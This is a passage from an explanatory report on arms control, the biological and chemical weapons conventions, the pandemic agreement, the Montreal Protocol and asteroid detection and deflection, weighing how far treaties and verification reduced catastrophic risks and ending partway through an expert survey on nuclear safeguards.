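Little had followed by early December. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or among the three, although he thought the summit might help bring detailed discussions closer. On 25 November the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would continue working on the subjects the leaders had discussed, but no three-way consultations on nuclear risks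 were planned, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026). A promise to keep talking is weak evidence that anything will change, since the five original nuclear powers had endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Treaties and the rival explanations

Much of the fall in warhead numbers happened without treaties. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967 and had already fallen to about 22,000 by 1989, before any treaty had cut long-range forces, mostly because the armed forces retired old weapons. It then halved to about 11,000 by September 1994, shortly before START I took effect. Some of these later cuts were made in anticipation of that treaty, which the two sides had signed in 1991. Many came from separate pledges that year by Presidents Bush and Gorbachev to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons,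 without a treaty or inspectors. With the Cold War ending, both governments had less use for the weapons and good reason to save money.

Détente, an easing of tension between rivals, also helps explain why the treaties exist. Governments signed most of them when relations were improving, so better relations may have produced both the treaties and the cuts. The best evidence that treaties have some effect of their own comes from periods when relations got worse. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's bases for another six years, and both governments met New START's limits by the treaty's deadline of February 2018. China, which no such treaty covered, roughly doubled its arsenal between 2019 and 2025. The comparison is only suggestive, since China started with far fewer weapons and Russia may have stayed within the limits because exceeding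 them would have been expensive.

Deterrence can lead countries to either shrink or expand their nuclear arsenals. Once a country can survive an attack and still retaliate, extra warheads add little, which makes cuts easier. But a government that fears losing this ability has a reason to build more. The ABM Treaty was meant to reduce that fear by limiting missile defences. After the United States withdrew from the treaty, Russia cited American missile defences when it announced new weapons designed to get past them. This gives some support to the treaty's logic, though Russia might have wanted the weapons anyway.

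The case for treaties is stronger on proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and American pressure explain part of the difference. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret programmes. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as apartheid was ending and the threats on its borders were fading. Membership did not stop Libya from running a secret programme for years, which it gave up only in 2003 after negotiations with Britain and the United States.

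The treaty often worked alongside these other causes. When South Korea ratified it in 1975 under American pressure, the treaty gave Washington a specific demand to make and gave inspectors a legal right to check compliance. When the Soviet Union broke up, thousands of its warheads were in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All three joined the treaty as non-nuclear states and sent the warheads to Russia. Money and security promises helped persuade them, and Ukraine did not control the launch codes, but keeping the weapons would have been easier without a widely accepted rule against new nuclear states. Fuhrmann and Lupu's statistical estimate also suggests that the treaty had some effect. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, and its later invasion will make similar bargains harder to reach.

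New START's expiry may help distinguish between these explanations. Both countries can add warheads to existing missiles fairly quickly. If they stay near the old limits for several years without a treaty, cost and deterrence were probably the main reasons for their restraint. A rapid build-up would suggest that the treaty had been limiting them, although worse relations and China's growing arsenal could also explain it.

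## Agreements on biological weapons, chemical weapons and pandemics

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapon for every member. These two bans are useful to compare because the biological convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, while the chemical convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate.

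### What the treaties forbid and who checks

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned their use in war. Because the convention defines what is banned by its purpose rather than by a list of organisms, it covers germs that nobody has invented yet. But it lets a laboratory keep anthrax bacteria to test vaccines, so judging whether a country is complying requires judging its intentions.

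A government that suspects another of a violation can call a meeting of members or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022 that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work, but only China voted with it for an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can separately send experts to investigate an alleged attack. Since 1987, members have also agreed to report every year on facilities such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but many don't, and nobody checks the reports.

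The Chemical Weapons Convention bans possession and use, and requires members to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have. It also covers ordinary industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The first contains toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, such as the nerve agent sarin (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025). The third includes chemicals that factories use in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that is also an ingredient of plastics. Companies report what they make, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit some of the plants. Independent laboratories analyse the inspectors' samples.

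The treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which one member demands a short-notice visit to any place in another's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse. No government has ever requested one, probably in part because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might reveal what its spies knew.

The two treaties have very different resources. The budget below for the biological weapons treaty is the figure Toby Ord gave in 2020, which he noted was smaller than the budget of an average McDonald's restaurant. The budget for the chemical weapons treaty comes from a decision published by the OPCW (2025).

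| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4, one of them funded only until 2027 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | $1.4 million (2020) | €82.9 million (2026) |
| Routine inspections of industry | None | 210 planned for 2026 |

Even the larger budget pays for inspections at only a small share of chemical plants each year. About 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so at 210 visits a year the average plant would be inspected once every 24 years, although inspectors go to the riskiest ones more often. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), a statement to the other members, urged the agency to return to the 241 inspections a year it carried out before the COVID-19 pandemic. The agency plans to do so in 2027, but when the members approved the budget, 32 of them were behind with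 their payments.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug-making organisation that secretly developed weapons alongside military laboratories. At its peak the programme may have employed 60,000 people at dozens of sites, though such estimates rely heavily on former officials' memories. Its scientists worked on plague, antibiotic-resistant anthrax, and smallpox, which the World Health Organization (WHO) declared eradicated in 1980.

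Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed the United States had a similar secret programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found they had been out of use for years. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Regular inspections might therefore have exposed Soviet cheating and also shown Soviet officials that the threat they used to justify it did not exist.

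On 2 April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security services seized hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to inspect the site. Soviet officials repeated the story about meat, which several American scientists found plausible.

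The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the question after the Soviet Union collapsed. They visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory on the day of the release. Animals had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction. The hidden samples confirmed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson's team estimated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores. The wind carried them away from the city centre, so the number of deaths depended partly on luck.

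Outsiders learned about the wider programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. Under pressure from British and American leaders, Mikhail Gorbachev allowed visits to four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to further visits, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s over access to military laboratories, which Russia has never opened to outsiders. The United States still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

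For about 17 years, one of the treaty's founders ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while the treaty stayed in force. A statistical study that recorded only whether a treaty still existed would have counted the treaty as a success.

### Destroying the declared chemical stockpiles

Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes, most of it held by Russia and the United States. Inspectors watched the destruction and checked the quantities. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline, mainly because burning or neutralising old nerve agents safely is slow and expensive.

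The treaty only partly explains the destruction of chemical weapons. Both superpowers had agreed to large cuts in 1990, when the Cold War was ending and the weapons were becoming a burden. India is better evidence that the treaty itself had an effect. Its government had denied having chemical weapons, but declared about 1,000 tonnes after joining and destroyed the stockpile under inspection.

### Syria and the nerve agent attacks

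In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. To avoid American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a deal between the United States and Russia. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Agency Chief Says Damascus Meetings First Step Towards Improved Ties*, 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients were then destroyed. Removing that much during a civil war was a considerable achievement, but President Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared everything.

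Assad's forces also kept using chemical weapons. Investigators concluded that the forces had dropped chlorine from helicopters and attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in April 2017. Removing Syria's chlorine would have been impractical because water companies use it to disinfect drinking water.

The inspectors were good at identifying chemicals and noticing gaps in Syria's account, but they could not move freely or punish anyone. They reached Douma two weeks after an attack there in April 2018. At first they were not allowed to say who was responsible for attacks. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW had that power from 2015, but Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017. No country has a veto at the OPCW, so its members voted in 2018 to let the agency's own investigators name those responsible. In 2021, after the investigators had blamed Syria's air force for several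 attacks, members suspended Syria's voting rights.

The inspectors made much faster progress after Assad fell in December 2024. The new authorities gave them full access, but 19 of the 26 problems they had identified in Syria's declaration were still unresolved in June 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Syria had declared 26 sites, and Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. OPCW members restored Syria's vote in July 2026. The next month, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

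Assassinations are even harder to prevent. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Skripal survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, later died after handling a discarded bottle of it. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived being poisoned with a similar agent in 2020. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the British and German findings. In 2019, members added Novichok agents to the first schedule. Russia denies responsibility. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Skripal attack and over a chemical believed to have killed Navalny in 2024 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026)).

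An assassin needs so little nerve agent that inspectors would not find it in any realistic number of factory visits. The treaty's inspections are much better suited to stopping a country from rebuilding a battlefield arsenal.

### Why biology is harder to inspect

The same problem of small quantities affects every biological weapon, because germs multiply. If a millionth of a gram of bacteria doubled every hour without running out of food or space, it would become a tonne in about 40 hours. Real cultures slow down long before that, but a government could still destroy its stocks before an inspection and regrow them from a single vial. Nuclear inspectors can look for eight missing kilograms of plutonium, but there is no equivalent amount for bacteria.

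The same steel tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so equipment alone doesn't prove what a site is for. Traces of dangerous germs may also have an innocent explanation, since many of these germs occur in nature. Defensive research often looks like weapons work because scientists need the pathogen to test a vaccine against it.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose ten of 10,000 biological facilities are secretly making weapons. If an inspection identifies 80% of the weapons sites and wrongly flags 2% of the others, inspecting every facility would produce eight real discoveries and about 200 false alarms. Checking the flagged sites again with the same accuracy would leave about six real discoveries and four false alarms, provided the errors in the two checks were independent. In practice, a cover story that fooled one team might well fool the next. But the example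 shows why negotiators now discuss combining several kinds of evidence, such as declarations and visits.

Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can uncover a secret biological weapons program. In 1988 it imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. This made UN inspectors suspicious in the 1990s, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. The inspectors had far stronger powers than any ordinary treaty would give them, because Iraq had accepted those powers after losing a war.

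### The protocol of 2001 and the new talks

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add inspections. Under the 2001 draft, governments would have had to declare their main biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen sites and investigated suspected violations.

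The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch or deter a determined cheat, and that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. They also warned that a clean report on a guilty country might create false confidence. Supporters, including the European Union, replied that the protocol did not need to be perfect. They argued that a government hiding a weapons programme would have to lie in a legal declaration and keep the lie consistent for years, and that other members would have a new right to investigate.

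The visits to Biopreparat in 1991 support parts of both arguments. Western experts saw production capacity too large for the vaccines the sites claimed to make, and a scientist mentioned work on smallpox that officials then denied. But their hosts had prepared for them and had innocent explanations for everything, and the visitors knew which sites to see only because a defector had told them. The protocol would probably have made a programme that size harder to hide, but it would not have done much against a small one. Secrecy was also a real concern, as with the missile inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe. It is a less convincing reason to have no inspections at all, since the chemical industry accepted them.

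The talks stopped for two decades. In 2022 members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, including its verification. The group decides by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that by the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, including nearly all the points on what verification talks should cover. But no country has to stand by its agreement to any part if the whole report fails.

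Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned wording about legally binding measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Export controls are another old dispute. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a divide between countries that want easier access to materials and technology and those that want to keep the right to refuse sales. The final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

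Even if the negotiations succeeded, they would not provide any inspectors. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), an earlier version of the text, proposed expanding the staff to seven and creating another group to develop verification measures. That group would report to a conference due in 2032, so inspections could hardly begin before the treaty was almost 60 years old.

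### The Pandemic Agreement

A good response to outbreaks would help even if nobody could tell whether a disease came from nature, an accident or an attack. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. It would commit countries to improve disease surveillance and laboratory safety, strengthen their health systems and spread vaccine production more widely. It would give the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, and countries would face no penalty for failing to comply.

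The hardest part of the pandemic agreement is an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. A country that detects a new virus is supposed to send samples and genetic data abroad quickly so that others can develop vaccines, but it may then be unable to buy them. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu in 2007 for this reason. Under the agreement, drug companies that join the system would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. This gives countries a reason to report outbreaks promptly. If infections double every five days, a government that hides an outbreak for 20 days lets it grow sixteenfold.

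No country can ratify the agreement yet, because it opens for signature only once members adopt the annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Members missed the original deadline of May 2026 for the annex, and the new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). In September, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, left the WHO in January 2026, so even a finished annex may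 cover much less of the world's vaccine supply than its designers intended.

### Norms and detection

Nearly all the world's countries have remained members of both weapons treaties despite serious violations. No government openly claims a right to biological or chemical weapons, whereas nine have nuclear weapons and most of them say so. The Soviet Union, Syria and Russia all denied the accusations against them, which suggests that admitting to them would have done them harm. CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention a major part of the credit for preventing the widespread adoption of biological weapons that many people had feared.

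That is plausible but hard to prove. Armies have their own reasons to dislike germs, which work slowly and may infect the side that uses them, and the United States gave up its biological weapons before the treaty existed. A norm may also stop governments from boasting about a weapon without stopping them from making it. The norm failed to stop the Soviet Union, which we know largely because two men defected. A smaller programme with no accident and no defectors would leave the same record as no programme at all.

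The chemical inspectorate has a better record of finding violations, but it covers the smaller danger, since an engineered virus could spread from person to person and kill people on every continent, which sarin cannot do. Detecting violations did not protect Syrians, because Russia shielded Assad at the Security Council. But the inspectors kept the case open by reporting on Syria every month for more than a decade. When its government changed, they already had a list of unanswered questions, and Syrian officials were finally willing to answer them.

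## International action on ozone loss and asteroid impact

People now leave less to chance with ozone loss and asteroid impacts than they did in 1970. Countries have stopped making nearly all the chemicals that destroy ozone, and astronomers have found nearly all the nearby asteroids big enough to cause a global catastrophe. Both problems involve much less secrecy than weapons inspection, where governments often have something to hide.

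### How CFCs destroy ozone

The ozone layer in the upper atmosphere, or stratosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators in the 1930s, and later in spray cans and foam, because these gases are not toxic, do not burn and hardly react with anything. Their stability also lets them last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine, which came mainly from fire extinguishers and pesticides, is even more destructive.

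Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica, where a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air. Clouds form in this air, and reactions on the cloud particles help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone (NOAA, 2026).

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in it over Antarctica in 1985. In Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), the atmospheric scientist Laura Revell says that continued CFC emissions at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the whole ozone layer by the middle of this century. That is the worst case, since the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and some countries would have acted without a treaty.

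### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave poorer countries ten more years. With those cuts alone, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. But the treaty also required regular scientific reviews, and members tightened the requirements as the evidence grew. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996, while poorer countries had until 2010.

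Members can tighten the timetable for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds even those who voted against it, although in practice they have relied on consensus. This rule resembles the binding vote that protected the shared pool in Hauser's experiment. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Fixed timetables also spared members from having to agree on exactly how much chlorine would be too much, which avoided the uncertainty that ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's game.

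The treaty gave countries two strong reasons to join. Members may not trade CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose more suppliers and customers each time another country joined. Since the early 1990s, a fund paid for by richer countries has also covered poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. Only $360 million of that is new money, and the total is down from $965 million for the previous three years. Every country has now ratified the original treaty.

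Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but the atmosphere responds slowly. CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, stays in the air for about 50 years on average, so roughly half of today's CFC-11 will remain in 35 years even if emissions stop. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to where they were before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 UN assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

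A single year's ozone hole is poor evidence of how well the treaty is working, because weather has a large effect on it. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but an unusually strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger, or 14% above its average area, if ozone-depleting substances were still at their peak. The treaty has therefore made bad years less severe, although chance still determines when they occur.

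The Montreal Protocol also helped create a new problem, because many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed to cut HFCs too, under the Kigali Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the following year. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. If members had been unable to add new chemicals to the treaty, protecting the ozone layer would have led to more warming from HFCs.

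### The CFC-11 violation

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no CFC-11 production. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues found that the amount in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, which suggested illegal production. Investigators from an environmental group then found foam manufacturers in China who admitted to using the gas. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. China's government closed illegal factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

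Scientists detected this violation without entering a factory, because CFC-11 spreads through the air and has no natural source. Weapons inspectors have no such advantage. Still, it took about six years for anyone to report the violation, and scientists needed monitoring stations downwind to find its source. Nobody has traced the rest of the increase in emissions, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable stations nearby.

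This weakness remains. WMO has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery as the monitoring network shrinks, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At the Kigali meeting, members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions and measures against illegal trade, but agreed on neither. They also have not explained why the air contains more HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions can account for.

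Legal emissions may matter more than illegal ones. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as ingredients for other chemicals because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that these leaks are slowing the recovery. The delay could be seven years at middle latitudes, according to Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery* (2026).

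### How luck helped the ozone treaty

Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought humanity had been extremely lucky that industry based its products on chlorine instead of bromine. With bromine, he said in his Nobel lecture, there could have been a severe ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s. Nobody knew enough at the time to choose chlorine for this reason. The British scientists who found the hole had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging it.

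The economics were favourable too. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, with the American firm DuPont producing about a quarter, so governments had few businesses to persuade. The largest producers could expect to profit from selling substitutes. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the country roughly $20 billion over the long term and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted.

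It was lucky that good substitutes were chemically possible, but the prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to develop them. DuPont had dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty seemed likely. The trade limits and the fund were deliberate choices, and without them China and India might well have stayed out of the treaty.

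### From unknown asteroids to a catalogue

An asteroid more than about 1 km across could cause a global catastrophe by throwing up enough dust to ruin harvests. Until the 1990s, astronomers had found only a minority of the asteroids this large that come near Earth, so one could have been on course to hit within a decade without anyone knowing.

Survey telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times a night, and software picks out anything that moves against the stars. A few nights of measurements give a rough orbit, later ones refine it, and computers project the orbit a century ahead. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the nearby asteroids over 1 km within ten years, and it reached that goal slightly late. Astronomers have now found about 95% of them, and none is on course to hit Earth in the next century. They can estimate how many remain undiscovered by checking how often surveys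 detect asteroids that are already known. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids that a new survey detects are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete.

The surveys gave astronomers a better estimate of the risk of an impact, but did not change whether an asteroid would hit. Ord puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid 1 to 10 km across at about one in 6,000 in an average century, but only about one in 120,000 in the next century, because astronomers have ruled out nearly all the candidates. If they had found an asteroid on a collision course, people would probably have had decades to respond.

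Among smaller asteroids, astronomers have found a little under half of those over 140 m across, which could devastate a region. The US Congress had told NASA to find 90% of them by 2020. Telescopes on the ground also cannot see objects that approach from the direction of the sun. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 m across came from that direction undetected and exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, injuring about 1,500 people. NASA is building an infrared space telescope partly to find asteroids that current searches miss.

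### The warning about 2024 YR4

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a group of organisations and individual astronomers set up on the UN's recommendation. If an asteroid has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth, the network must notify the UN and a group of space agencies that plans possible missions. WBHM's *Astronomers are tracking an asteroid that could hit Earth in 2032* reports that the network issued its first such notice on 29 January 2025. IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) gave an asteroid called 2024 YR4 a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The asteroid was big enough to destroy a city but not to cause a global catastrophe.

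The estimate rose to about 3% in February before falling sharply, which is normal when astronomers narrow down an orbit. Suppose that on the day of the possible impact the asteroid could be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every position equally likely, and the Earth, about 12,700 km wide, lies on that line. The chance of impact is about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2%. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the actual chance at 0.004% on 24 February, less than four weeks after the first notice. An impact on the Moon remained possible until March 2026, when observations from the James Webb Space Telescope ruled it out.

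The network did its job well by following a rule its members had agreed on in advance, publishing the odds of impact while they were still rising, and getting observatories around the world to collect the data that settled whether the asteroid would hit Earth. But chance played a part in the discovery, since a telescope in Chile first recorded the asteroid two days after its closest approach to Earth. The network can also only give warnings and advice. If the odds had kept rising, national governments would have had to make the hardest decision, about who would launch a mission and who would pay for it.

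### Deflection and the Sagan–Ostro objection

A deflection mission might well have worked. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 m across that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. NASA had defined success as changing Dimorphos's orbital period by at least 73 seconds. The collision shortened it by about 33 minutes, from just under 12 hours, partly because debris flying off the surface added to the push. This was only one test, and an asteroid with a different structure might respond differently.

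Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro objected to deflection systems in 1994. Anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Ignoring gravity, about 3,600 asteroids pass within the Moon's distance of Earth for every one that hits, because that distance is about 60 times the Earth's radius and the target area grows with the square of the distance. A country that could move asteroids that far would therefore have thousands of times as many chances to cause an impact as to prevent one. The natural risk is also so low that a small chance of misuse could outweigh it. If a permanent system for moving large asteroids had a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing an impact, that risk would be about 12 times Ord's estimate of the natural one.

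One reply to the concern that a deflection system could send asteroids toward Earth is to limit its strength. A system that can move an asteroid by only two Earth radii could misdirect about eight harmless ones for every real threat, instead of thousands. This limit is imperfect because the same push moves an asteroid about five times as far in ten years as in two. Another reply is that asteroids make poor weapons. An attacker would have to wait years for a suitable one, and other countries' telescopes could detect the change in its orbit in time to push it back. A government with nuclear missiles already has a faster and more accurate way to attack. These replies work well against the fear of a military attack, but less well against the fear of a mistake or of somebody who wants to kill everyone.

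Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, draw a political conclusion from the objection, citing Sagan's view that a deflection system would increase the risk of extinction unless global institutions could build enough trust between countries. Trust would matter even if nobody had bad intentions. The possible impact sites of the asteroid 2024 YR4 lay along a strip from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. A mission that pushed such an asteroid too weakly could move the impact from one country to another, and the second country would want a say beforehand.

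The objection is a good reason not to build a powerful deflection system before anyone needs it. It hardly applies to surveys, which cannot move asteroids and give people time to build a deflection system later. DART did move an asteroid, but such a small push would be of little use to an attacker.

### Why weapons are harder

Ozone loss and asteroids share several features that make cooperation easier, and weapons lack the most important of them.

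| | Ozone loss | Asteroids | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can experts measure the danger? | Yes | Yes, for objects they have found | Only very roughly | Hardly at all |
| Can outsiders check without entering a site? | Mostly | Yes | They can count missile silos but not stored warheads | Rarely |
| Is protection affordable? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and cuts save money | Yes |
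| Could a country gain a military advantage by refusing to cooperate? | No | Very little | Yes | Possibly |

Military rivalry is a much bigger obstacle to arms control than cost. It also makes the danger harder to measure, because governments have good military reason to hide missiles, unlike refrigerators. Trade limits and subsidies are also less effective against a government that believes its survival depends on a weapon, such as North Korea's.

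Some measures against war, such as advance notice of missile launches, do meet most of these conditions. Detecting disease outbreaks is also closer to the ozone case than to arms control, because every country benefits from an early warning and outsiders can sometimes find a new virus by testing travellers or sewage. A government may still hide an outbreak to protect its trade and tourism, so poorer countries in particular may need the kind of financial help the ozone fund provides.

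## Expert forecasts of what new safeguards would achieve

Past agreements are a limited guide to safeguards that governments have never tried, so researchers have asked specialists how much each one would reduce risk and how likely governments are to adopt it. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, and Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, ran the largest such survey of nuclear experts. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) reports the answers of 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

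Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Over about 21 years, these amount to yearly risks of roughly 0.25% and 0.05%. The 0.1% yearly risk that Beard drew from earlier estimates for nuclear war falls between them. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 1% or less and another quarter giving 18.5% or more.

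### Six proposed safeguards

The survey then described six policies:

- A crisis communications network would connect the leaders of all nuclear-armed states through encrypted equipment that keeps working when ordinary systems fail. Unlike the existing hotline between Washington and Moscow, it would let several leaders talk at once.
- In a failsafe review, each nuclear-armed government would look for ways that a false alarm, a technical fault or human error could lead to a launch, and plan how to prevent them.
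- The five original nuclear powers would agree on how to judge the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and suspend the most dangerous uses.
- All nuclear-armed states would ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.
- An American president who wanted to launch nuclear weapons would need approval from other senior officials, starting with the vice president and the Speaker of the House.
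- The five original powers, India and Pakistan would sign a treaty against making new material for bombs, but could keep their existing stocks.

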